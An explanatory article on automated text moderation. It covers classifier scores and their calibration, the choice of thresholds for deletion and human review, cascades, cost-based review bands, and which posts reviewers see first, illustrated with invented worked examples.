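# Human review, cascades and automatic removal in text moderation

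## What a moderation classifier outputs and three ways to act on it

Text moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service publishes, restricts or takes down. Large services receive more text than any staff could read, so they use classifiers to sort it first. Classifiers are programs that have learned from labelled examples to score a text for categories such as hate or harassment. The service must decide in advance whether a given score leads to publication, review by a human moderator, a check by a second, more careful model, or deletion without human review.

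Even ordinary comments can be hard to classify. Suppose a reader writes this under a local newspaper's match report, with the slur spelled out: "Man behind us called our keeper a [slur]. Say that word near my kids again and I'm getting the steward." The reader is condemning the word, which a sensible rule against hate speech permits. But the comment contains a slur, an angry imperative and something close to a threat, as does much real abuse. Philosophers of language would say that the reader mentions the slur rather than uses it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that the language models of the time often confused the two.

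### What comes back from the model

The simplest output is one score per category. OpenAI's developer guide for its free moderation service lists an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category. The match comment might score 0.86 for hate, 0.47 for harassment and close to 0 for sexual content (the figures are invented). The newspaper then needs a threshold, the score at which its system switches from one action to another. A hate threshold of 0.8 would catch this comment, but 0.9 would let it through.

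A harmless comment of this kind could quite plausibly get a high score. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran 300 posts containing slurs through eight language-model systems, including OpenAI's moderation model. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, as a term of pride or camaraderie. OpenAI's model often gave the reclaimed posts elevated scores for hate and harassment, while some derogatory posts scored near zero.

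It is tempting to read 0.86 as an 86% chance that the comment breaks the rules. That holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they agree with how often posts at each score really do violate. And vendors mean different things by their numbers. Perspective, a scoring service from the Google unit Jigsaw that many news sites have used, defines toxicity as language rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Its score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment that way, as Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, point out, and does not measure how bad the comment is. A mild rudeness that everybody recognises can therefore outscore a veiled threat. (Perspective itself is on its way out: Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and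 Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.)

Other products do grade severity. Microsoft's *Harm categories* rates the consequences of showing a text from 0 to 7. Level 4 hate includes slurs intended to hurt a group, while the example for level 1 is a sentence protesting police killings of Black people. The match comment belongs near the bottom of that scale if the model recognizes who is speaking and why. Amazon's scores are easier to misread because they also run from 0 to 1. AWS's *Score definitions* allows only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1) for how strongly a text matches the definition of a check. A threshold of 0.8 can therefore change meaning when copied from one vendor's product to another's.

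Language models can apply a developer's written policy to a comment and return something closer to a moderator's note. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the organisation ROOST for a model that anyone can download and run, shows a sample output with a verdict, the numbers of the rules involved, a confidence level in words and a one-sentence rationale. For the match comment, a good answer would be "no violation", with the reason that the author reports a slur in order to object to it. Some language models produce a score instead. Google's ShieldGemma calculates its score from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a text violates a given policy.

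A rationale helps a reviewer see which rule the model applied, but it is weaker evidence that the decision is right. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations used many more words from those definitions, whichever verdict they reached, while the verdicts improved for some models and got worse for others. They tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

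### The human labels behind the score

Whatever its form, the output comes from judgments that people made earlier. Rieder and Skop report that, for Perspective's main models, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw combined their answers into one label. The workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, and the finished model also scores each text alone. Someone who reads the line about the goalkeeper without the match report above it has less context than any reader of the newspaper.

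Jigsaw trained a second set of models on 16 million comments that *New York Times* moderators had already handled, using the tags that recorded why they rejected a comment. Those tags were never meant as training data. A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that one tag, "inflammatory", accounted for most rejections, and that finer tags would have been better. A site that uses these models partly adopts the newspaper's idea of a good comment section, along with its vague tags.

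OpenAI draws on more kinds of material. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) mentions de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning, which means labelling the posts that will most improve the next model. A model can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate, a problem close to that of the match comment, and the synthetic examples address this. OpenAI's staff wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank sometimes with a demographic group and sometimes with an object, such as a black blanket, so that the same sentence frame appeared with both labels.

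The quality of labels depends on who supplies them. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who work in moderation, considers trained moderators the most reliable source because they know the policy best. User reports are less reliable, partly because some people report innocent users to harass them. The association also notes that text about hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech. People in the groups targeted by hate speech are more likely to write about it, so the errors affect them disproportionately.

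### Two kinds of error, and why rare violations make one of them common

A wrong removal, or false positive, is a permitted post that the system takes down. A missed violation, or false negative, is a violating post that it leaves up. Gligorić and colleagues measured both, using hateful statements paired with expert-written replies countering them. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did better, at about 9% and 20%, though the sample was small, with margins of error of 5 to 9 percentage points.

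Both errors appeared together, and on a larger scale, on the streaming platform Twitch. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments on private channels through AutoMod, the platform's machine-learning filter for live chat. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, it caught every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. The filter evidently relied on the slurs themselves.

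Precision is the share of removed posts that did violate the rules, and recall is the share of all violating posts that the system catches. Lowering a threshold catches more violations but usually flags more permitted posts too, so recall rises while precision usually falls. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that violate the rules.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 comments, 1,000 (1%) violate the rules and 99,000 do not. The classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted comments, and the site removes every flagged comment.

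- Violating comments removed: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- Permitted comments removed: 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980
- Precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 1,980) = 31%

More than two-thirds of removals are mistakes, even though the classifier classifies 97.9% of all comments correctly. This is because the 2% error rate applies to non-violating comments, which are 99 times as common as violating ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that approved every comment would be right 99% of the time.

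If a classifier has recall *r* and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of permitted comments, its precision at prevalence *p* is *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same classifier, with the same error rates, would have a precision of 92% if one comment in five violated the rules. To reach even 90% at a prevalence of 1%, without losing recall, it could wrongly flag only about one permitted comment in a thousand.

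Test results often don't show this, because test sets rarely resemble live traffic. Gligorić and colleagues had a harmless reply for every hateful statement, and about 41% of Chance and Chang's posts were derogatory. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it reported scores of 0.790 for hate and 0.832 for harassment on a public test set. These scores average precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. They depend on the share of violations in the test data, so a site with far fewer violations should expect lower scores.

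### The same comment under three patterns

In a deployment with a *human in the loop*, a person decides some or all cases before, or soon after, the action takes effect. Suppose the newspaper sends its moderators every comment with a hate score in a review band between 0.6 and 0.95, which includes the match comment at 0.86. A moderator reads the comment alongside the match report and the surrounding thread, sees that the author is quoting, and approves it. If the moderator gets it wrong, a colleague can reverse the decision, or the author can appeal. The width of the band is limited by review capacity, the number of posts the available reviewers can judge in a given time.

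How much a person actually decides varies widely. Rieder and Skop describe Moderator, a tool that Jigsaw built with the *New York Times*. Its operators use sliders to select a range of scores, then act on all the comments in that range at once. In a sense, a person has approved or rejected each of those comments, but they may not have read it.

A *cascade* is a sequence of checks, starting with the cheapest, in which each stage decides the clear cases and passes the rest on. At OpenAI, small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall select content for the slower internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard to examine. At the newspaper, a small classifier would approve most of the day's comments within moments and pass on the one about the goalkeeper. A language model would compare it with the newspaper's policy and return "no violation", and the comment would stay up without human review. If the case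 had been ambiguous, the policy could have sent it to a moderator, as OpenAI recommends. A cascade can end with a person or a machine, and many systems with a human in the loop are also cascades. Later stages can correct the first stage's false alarms, but they never receive the content it approved, so a violation it misses stays up until a reader reports it.

Under *full automation*, the model's output triggers the action, and a person reviews the case only if someone appeals. With a removal threshold of 0.8, the match comment disappears almost immediately after posting. Whoever chose 0.8 in effect made the decision, perhaps months earlier and without this comment in mind. Correction depends on the author noticing the removal, finding the appeal form and deciding that a comment about a football match is worth appealing. OpenAI advises against using its scores this way and tells developers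 to treat them as signals for their own policy.

The objection applies much more to removals than to approvals. Some of the tools that Rieder and Skop describe publish comments below a certain score without human review, and a large service could hardly review them all by hand. Automatic approval also lets some violations through, but the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

### Review before publication and review after it

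Whether a person reviews a comment and when they review it are separate choices. In review before publication, the match comment stays hidden until a moderator reviews it. Readers never see a violation that the moderator catches, but everyone in the queue has to wait, including people who did nothing wrong. A remark about a match may interest few people by the next morning, and in live chat a delay of a few minutes is about as bad as deletion. Twitch limits the delay by holding only the messages that AutoMod flags, which the channel's moderators see in a separate view. Other messages go straight to the chat.

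In review after publication, the comment appears at once and a moderator reads it later because a classifier or a user has flagged it. The author loses nothing in the meantime, but if the comment is abusive, its target can read it until a moderator reviews it. A service can also hide a flagged comment immediately and have a person confirm or undo that soon afterwards. This still counts as having a human in the loop, but until the reviewer acts, the author is no better off than under full automation.

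Some sites act even earlier. The Spanish newspaper *El País* has used Perspective to warn commenters before they submit a comment. After such a warning, the person who wrote the match comment could replace the slur with asterisks, or post the comment unchanged and risk moderation.

### Why most systems mix the patterns

Most systems combine these arrangements by category and by score. Near or exact matches, as in profanity filters and copyright checks, are easier to automate than hate speech, which depends heavily on context. For this reason, the TSPA treats the choice between people and automation as a matter of degree. Twitch lets each channel set the strictness for profanity and discriminatory language separately. Some of the test messages that Shukla and colleagues sent on Twitch, most of them containing slurs, reached neither the chat nor the moderators. The researchers suspect that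 a platform-wide filter acts before AutoMod.

Within a single category, the score can determine which pattern applies. In the TSPA's example, the system automatically removes anything scoring above 0.99 and queues anything from 0.8 to 0.99 for human review. The match comment, at 0.86, would go to a person under that rule. A classifier that gave the slur as much weight as AutoMod did might score the comment at 0.995. The system would then remove it automatically, and a person would read it only if its author appealed.

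## Setting the thresholds

The cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.99 in the TSPA's example are round numbers, and so are vendors' defaults. The vendor Moderation API flags a text at 0.5 unless the customer changes the setting. Protecto's *Scoring System* lists a user warning for toxicity scores above 0.6 and a block for scores above 0.85. Such numbers are starting points at best, because the vendor has not seen the adopting site's posts. A score of 0.8 can mean a 90% chance of a violation on one site and less than a 50% chance on another.

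A platform can work out its own thresholds by labeling a random sample of its posts, comparing the scores with the labels, recalibrating the scores, deciding how much weight to give each kind of error, and then setting thresholds separately for each category and language.

### Comparing scores with labels

Trained moderators should label the sample under the platform's own rules, seeing each post in its thread. The sample has to be random, because posts that users have reported or the classifier has flagged contain far more violations than ordinary traffic and would make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

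Consider an invented platform that receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 20,000 (2%) violate its rules. Its classifier scores them as follows.

| Classifier score | Posts per day | Violating posts | Share that violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 6,000 | 5,880 | 98% |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| 0.30 to 0.80 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| Below 0.30 | 954,000 | 2,120 | 0.2% |

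These scores are overconfident. If they were calibrated, at least 80% of the posts scored between 0.80 and 0.99 would violate the rules, but only 70% do. Of the posts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, 17% violate the rules, which is below even the lowest score in that range.

A real platform could only estimate these shares. A plain random sample of 5,000 posts would contain about 30 with a score of 0.99 or more, too few to tell whether deleting such posts without review is safe. It is more efficient to draw a few hundred posts at random from each score range and weight the results by the number of posts in that range. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its moderation service suggests starting with 50 rows per category. That will reveal only gross errors. If 49 of 50 top-scoring posts violate the rules, the true share could be anything from about 90% to over 99%.

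Researchers often summarise miscalibration in one number, the expected calibration error. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence. They take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. This average can hide poor calibration in a small share of traffic. Posts between 0.80 and 0.99 are only 1% of the example's traffic, so a gap of 20 percentage points there adds just 0.2 points to the total, although many of the consequential decisions fall in that range.

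*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a measure that is more useful for planning automatic deletion, the share of all items that a model gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. Two of the strongest classifiers in the paper's comparison, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence estimates than their accuracy would suggest.

Language models used for moderation usually seem to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, language models trained to check the messages going into and out of chatbots. For several of the models they plotted, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for user prompts and 11.4% for chatbot responses, and Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. The error also varied widely by dataset. For the original Llama Guard, it was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another,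 so somebody else's measurement is a weak guide to a model's calibration on one's own traffic.

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the proportion of posts with similar scores that were labeled as violations. The two most common methods in practice are Platt scaling (1999) and isotonic regression (2001), according to *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018).

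Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. If *f* is the classifier's output, the calibrated probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*Af* + *B*)), where *A* and *B* are the values that make the observed labels most likely. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017), which deals with loans, recommends fitting *A* and *B* on data that the classifier did not train on, to avoid overfitting.

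The choice of *f* matters when violations are rare. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports that plain Platt scaling, applied to scores between 0 and 1, severely underestimated the probability for the most likely positives. Using the log-odds of the score, ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), largely fixed this, because scores such as 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal but their odds differ by a factor of about ten.

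On the example platform, a reasonable fit multiplies the log-odds by 1.1 and subtracts 1.7. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, which becomes 0.72, or a probability of 67%. A score of 0.55 becomes 19% and one of 0.995 becomes 98%, close to the shares in the table. A post that scores 0.80 has only a 46% chance of violating the rules.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a violation never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled posts by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has the lower violation rate. Suppose 60% of posts just above 0.80 violate the rules, but only 54% of an equally large group just above 0.85 do. Isotonic regression assigns both groups a probability of 57%. The resulting curve is a staircase, which can follow odd shapes that Platt scaling misses, but a step based on a handful of labels may be mostly noise.

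The usual advice is therefore to prefer Platt scaling for small samples and isotonic regression for large ones. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic regression did better in experiments with rare categories and only tens of labels. Platt scaling's trouble with rare positives may explain some of this. A platform can fit both and compare them on held-out labels.

An even simpler correction, often used for language models, is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six small, older general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 2.7 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.85, and 9.0 lowers it to 0.62.

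However, half of Hu's items were harmful, and temperature scaling cannot adapt such a model to a platform where 2% are harmful. Dividing by a temperature leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but most of the correction in the example came from subtracting 1.7, which lowers every score. Platt scaling has a second parameter that can make this shift.

The effect of prevalence is larger than most people would guess. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose a score of 0.80 were a correct probability in such a dataset, with odds of 4 to 1. On a platform with one violation for every 49 permitted posts, the odds fall to 4 to 49, or a probability of about 8%. Even 0.99 would shrink to 67%. (This assumes that violating posts look alike in both places, and permitted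 ones too.)

Recalibration gives a platform a probability it can use to weigh the consequences of each decision, but none of these methods makes the classifier better at distinguishing harmful posts from harmless ones. They keep the order of the scores, except that isotonic regression can create ties, so a harmless joke that scored higher than a real threat will not drop below it.

### Pricing the errors

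Let *F* be the cost of a wrong removal, *M* the cost of a missed violation and *R* the cost of one review, and assume for now that reviewers never err. For a post with a calibrated probability *p* of violating the rules, the average costs are:

- Deleting it: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- Publishing it: *p* × *M*
- Having a person review it: *R*

Review is cheaper than publishing when *R* is less than *pM*, which means that *p* is above *R*/*M*. It is cheaper than deletion when *R* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *R*/*F*. The review band is therefore

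*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*.

Suppose a wrong removal costs as much as 20 reviews and a missed violation as much as 10, so that *F* = 20, *M* = 10 and *R* = 1. The platform should publish posts with a probability of violation *p* below 0.10, delete those above 0.95 and send the rest to reviewers. Without reviewers, it should delete posts when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), which here is 0.67, and publish the others. At that threshold, deleting and publishing both cost 6.67 on average. At any other value of *p*, one of them costs less, so if a review cost more than 6.67, no post would be worth reviewing.

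Chow (1957) applied the same reasoning to machines that read printed characters, assigning weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the wider study of classifiers that can abstain to Chow's work and Hellman's in 1970. Chow's rule for two classes, as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), gives any error a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of *c*. It rejects a case when *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*, where *p* is the probability that the case belongs to a given class. With *c* = 0.2, a person would review every case with *p* from 0.2 to 0.8. Moderation uses the same rule with different penalties for the two errors, so its review band is not centred on 0.5.

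Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. When a model estimates them from data, as every moderation classifier does, Hendrickx and colleagues favour choosing thresholds from the model's error rates on labelled examples. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also found that estimation errors make the rule's trade-off suboptimal, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. A platform can use the formula for a first guess, try thresholds on either side of it, add up the costs on labelled posts that it has not used for calibration, and keep the pair with the lowest total.

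The harder task is estimating the costs of a review and an undetected error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zefr, a content moderation company, did this. Zefr calculated the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate, and estimated the cost of an undetected error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Among thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 tested on held-out data, the best was consistently near 0.5. At that threshold, the system accepts the language model's decision if the estimated probability that it is correct is at least 0.5.

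Bachar and colleagues count the same loss twice, which makes review look more worthwhile than it is. They charge the full cost of each missed error and also subtract that cost for each error a reviewer catches. When both kinds of error cost the same, the band derived above exists only if a review costs less than half as much as an error, so at a review cost of 0.64 a platform should never pay for one.

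Lost customers are also a narrow measure of harm. Someone who receives a threat may not be a customer, and an author whose post is removed may never complain. A platform that cannot estimate these harms in money can still ask its policy staff how many reviews preventing one would be worth, since the thresholds depend only on ratios. The answers should differ by category. If preventing a missed threat is worth 100 reviews, the review band starts at 0.01, and if preventing a missed mild insult is worth 2, it starts at 0.50. *F* can vary too, for instance if a wrong removal also counts as a strike against the author's account.

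The choice of model also depends on how heavily misses count relative to false alarms and on how common harmful items are. Hu calculates a model's weighted error as (1 − *π*) × its false-alarm rate + *πλ* × its miss rate, where *π* is the prevalence of harmful items and *λ* is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. The large version of Qwen2.5 had the lowest weighted error when both errors counted equally and harmful items were common. At a prevalence of 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest, even though it missed 54% of harmful items, because it wrongly flagged only about 10% of benign ones.

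Hu's comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At a prevalence of 2%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the formula gives OLMo-2-7B a loss of 0.107 per post, compared with 0.02 for publishing everything. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on a live platform, because real traffic is easier to classify than benchmarks, some of which collect harmless texts that look harmful. The rate would still have to fall substantially before such a model's flags alone could justify deletion.

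### Three policies for the same million posts

If the example platform sets its thresholds at the boundaries in the table, it has three obvious policies. The last column uses the prices above and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Wrong removals | Recall | Reviews per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete from 0.80 | 3,120 | 64.4% | 0 | 133,600 |
| Delete from 0.99, review 0.80 to 0.99 | 120 | 64.4% | 10,000 | 83,600 |
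| Delete from 0.99, review 0.30 to 0.99 | 120 | 89.4% | 40,000 | 63,600 |

Deleting every post that scores 0.80 or higher removes 16,000 posts a day, of which 12,880 violate the rules. Precision is 80.5%, so 3,120 people a day lose a post that broke no rule. This policy is defensible for a platform without reviewers, given these error costs. Deleting only posts that score 0.99 or higher would spare 3,000 of those people but leave another 7,000 violations up, for a total cost of 143,600.

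Sending posts that score between 0.80 and 0.99 to reviewers, as in the TSPA's two-threshold scheme, prevents almost all wrong removals. Recall stays at 64.4% because the reviewers see only posts that the simpler policy would have deleted. Their job is to find the 3,000 permitted posts among these and keep them up.

Extending review down to 0.30 catches 5,000 violations that both of the other policies publish, and it requires 30,000 more reviews. Only one in six of those posts violates the rules, but the extra reviews cost 30,000 and prevent harm worth 50,000. Extending review below 0.30 makes no sense here, because a reviewer would read about 450 posts to find one violation.

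The widest band, 0.30 to 0.99, is also the closest to the rule. On the fitted curve, calibrated probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95 correspond to raw scores of about 0.39 and 0.986. A team that applied 0.10 and 0.95 to the raw scores without recalibrating would delete posts scoring 0.95, which have only about an 82% chance of violating policy, and would send reviewers posts scoring 0.10, which are almost all harmless.

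Some platforms can't review 40,000 posts a day. If one reviewer judges 500 posts a day (another invented figure), the wide band needs 80 reviewers working each day and the narrow one 20. The TSPA says a service might set its thresholds based on a limit on false positives, the capacity of its reviewers, or the setting in which it uses the model. Each of these lets a service choose thresholds without working through the full cost rule. A limit on wrong removals fixes the upper threshold, and review capacity then determines how far down the band can reach. If reviewers can handle only 20,000 posts a day, the order in which they review posts within the band also matters.

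When reviewers are scarce, each review of a doubtful post displaces another, so the effective *R* is higher than the reviewer's wage. In the range from 0.30 to 0.80, review is worthwhile until *R* reaches 1.67. Reviewer mistakes also narrow the band, because the platform pays for the review and sometimes still makes the wrong decision.

### Holding, downranking and warning

So far the only options have been deletion and publication. Anything milder than deletion harms the author less when the classifier is wrong, so it can be used when the predicted probability of a violation is lower.

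When a post falls in the review band, the platform can hold it until somebody has reviewed it or leave it visible in the meantime. If *D* is the harm done by delaying a permitted post and *E* is the harm a violating post does while it is visible, holding is better when *p* exceeds *D*/(*D* + *E*). With *D* = 1 and *E* = 4, the threshold is 0.20. In a live chat, *D* is larger, so the threshold is higher.

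Downranking, which the TSPA lists beside review and removal, leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people. Suppose downranking has a cost of 2 for a permitted post and 4 for a violating post, which can still do some harm. Its average cost is then 2 + 2*p*. A review costs less than that, so a platform with enough reviewers would not need downranking under these assumptions. Without reviewers, downranking has the lowest average cost at probabilities between 0.25 and 0.82, where the platform would otherwise publish posts below 0.67 and delete those above it. On the example platform, deleting from 0.99 and downranking from 0.80 to 0.99 would cost 107,600 a day, against 133,600 for deleting everything from 0.80. One objection is that authors may not notice that a post has been downranked, and so would not know to appeal.

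Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation for a comment system for news sites, describes a process that uses Perspective scores with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores above the threshold, its author sees a warning that it may be toxic and can edit it before posting. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears immediately. If it still scores too high, Coral withholds it and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

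This is a sensible way to use a limited number of reviews. Someone who wrote in anger gets a chance to calm down, and moderators only have to review comments whose authors did not change them enough. But if an edited comment scores below 0.8, no moderator checks whether the author removed the insult or merely respelled it. Coral also uses the same threshold for the warning and the hold. The warning could start at a much lower score, since a needless warning takes an author a few seconds, while a needless hold may keep them out of the whole conversation. Protecto's list sets the warning at 0.6 and the block at 0.85. It also sends texts to human review if they score above 0.7 for insults or above 0.5 for attacks on identity.

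### When a threshold stops meaning what it did

A threshold that worked when a platform set it can be wrong a month later, probably most often because the vendor has updated the model. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies relying on the model's scores may need recalibration over time.

The meaning of a score can also change from one model to the next. A forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier documentation in which OpenAI told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which introduced the company's current model, describes the scores as calibrated to reflect likelihood. A developer who had tuned a threshold of 0.4 on the old scores had no reason to expect similar results from it on the new ones. Calibration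 on OpenAI's data also does not guarantee calibration on a forum with different users and rules.

The shift can be large. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users stay on a fixed version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. When Perspective closes, its remaining users will need to set new thresholds from scratch, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

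An update can also push scores up. Suppose a new version lifts 6,000 of the example platform's posts a day from between 0.80 and 0.99 to above 0.99, and 70% of them violate the rules, as before. The platform still automatically deletes posts that score 0.99 or higher, but its wrong removals rise from 120 to 1,920 a day. A simple safeguard is to keep a fixed set of labelled posts, rescore it every day and stop automatic deletion when the scores move. Where the vendor allows it, the platform can also stay on one version until it has tested the next. A fixed set will not reveal changes in what users write, so the platform also needs to label new posts.

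Thresholds can also fail, less noticeably, when a system moderates several languages. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a single threshold assumes the model's confidence is equally well calibrated for all inputs. The TSPA notes that many language tools work best on English, which has more training data and more people who can check the results. Microsoft lists eight languages for its service and warns that the service might not detect harmful content in languages it has not been trained or tested on.

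Suppose that in one of the example platform's smaller languages, only 80% of posts scoring above 0.99 violate the rules. Deleting such a post costs 4 on average and reviewing it costs 1, so the platform should not remove any of them automatically. If that language made up a small part of the traffic, the problem would not show in the overall figure of 98%. Each automatic removal in that language would be ten times as likely to delete a permitted post as a removal elsewhere.

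The platform can set a separate threshold for each language, or recalibrate the scores for each language and keep one threshold. Both options need labels in every language, and small languages may have too few. In that case, sending high-scoring text to someone who reads the language is safer than using the English threshold. Thresholds are also worth checking for dialects and groups of users, as Microsoft recommends.

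A severity level can look like a probability, as Amazon's does. AWS states that the score describes the content and does not measure how sure the model is, so a value of 0.8 cannot be used as *p* in the cost rule. Microsoft's note describes four levels, 0, 2, 4 and 6, but in one place it glosses the highest as "6 (100%)", which could be misread as a probability. AssemblyAI's *How do content moderation severity scores work* describes a different system for transcripts of speech, in which each label has three numbers, for low, medium and high severity, that add up to 1. A value of 0.9 for "low" means that the model is fairly sure the passage is mild.

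A platform can treat each severity level as a category and measure the share of its posts that break the rules. If moderators label 300 posts at level 4 and find that 240 break the rules, then *p* is about 0.8 for that level, regardless of the vendor's name for it. The share can be low even when the model's severity rating is correct. Microsoft's example of a level 2 text is "you are an idiot", which a children's game would probably forbid but a political forum might well allow.

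## Choosing which posts the reviewers see

The example platform gets 40,000 posts a day in its review band, from 0.30 to 0.99, but its 20 reviewers can read only 10,000 of them. The platform therefore has to choose which posts they read.

Such shortages are common. In 2016 the *New York Times* could open comments on only about 10% of its articles because careful moderation took so long, according to Google's case study of the newspaper's move to Perspective.

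Moderators seem to find it easier to think about workload than about scores. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) reports that they could easily say what share of comments they could check, such as 20% a day, but were baffled when asked to tune two thresholds. The paper's method therefore starts from the share. It sorts labelled comments by score, tries each possible lower threshold, and sets the upper one so that 20% of comments fall between the two. It then keeps the pair that gives the most precise automatic decisions, with more weight on precision for accepted comments, because moderators worried more about publishing abuse than about rejecting something harmless.

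This fixes the size of the queue on an average day, but someone still has to decide which posts reviewers see first. Reviewers can start with the posts that have the highest scores, those the classifier is least certain about, those with the greatest expected harm (the probability of a violation times its severity times the expected views), or those users have reported.

### Highest scores or doubtful ones

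The best order for reviewing posts depends on what happens to the posts that nobody reads. On some platforms, only a person can take a post down, so unread posts stay up. On others, the classifier deletes or publishes the posts that reviewers do not reach. The table shows what 10,000 reviews achieve on the example platform under each arrangement. In the last column, the classifier deletes unread posts that score 0.80 or more and publishes the rest.

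| 10,000 reviews spent on | Violations removed, if only reviewers can delete | Mistakes corrected, if the classifier also deletes |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores | at least 8,680 | at most 1,320 |
| Scores from 0.80 to 0.99 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| A random part of 0.30 to 0.80 | about 1,670 | about 1,670 |

Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first works very well when only reviewers can delete, since nearly nine reviews in ten end in a removal. But if the classifier can also delete posts, this order wastes much of the reviewers' day. They make 6,000 reviews of posts the classifier would delete, and 98% of those deletions are correct. They would correct more than twice as many mistakes if they skipped those posts.

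This follows from the cost rule. If reviewers make no mistakes, a review saves the expected cost of the best automatic decision. When unread posts always stay up, that saving is *pM*, where *p* is the probability of a violation, so reviewers should see the posts with the highest *p* first. When the classifier can also delete posts, the saving is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*. With *M* = 10 and *F* = 20, a review then saves 1.7 at a probability of 0.17, 6 at 0.70 and only 0.4 at 0.98. The saving is largest at about 0.67, where deleting and publishing have the same expected cost.

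*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared the documentation of five commercial services and found that only Perspective's gave guidance on choosing thresholds. That guidance, in a copy kept by the developer tool ModsysML, suggests that a platform with only a few moderators could publish everything scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. It also suggests that a large publisher might review every comment and spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7.

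The first recommendation suits a small team because the moderators mostly read the comments most likely to break the rules. Published comments that score below 0.9 will include some abuse, but a few people could never have found most of it. The plan depends on the moderators keeping up with the comments they hold.

At the large publisher, a person decides every comment, so the score affects only how carefully the moderator reads. Most comments scored 0.05 or 0.95 need just a glance. For scores in the middle, a second reading or a look at the thread is more likely to change the decision.

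Both recommendations assume the scores can be read as probabilities. On the example platform's fitted curve, raw scores from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to probabilities of only 7% to 32%. A team that wanted to spend extra time on posts with probabilities from 30% to 70% would have to review those with raw scores from about 0.68 to 0.91.

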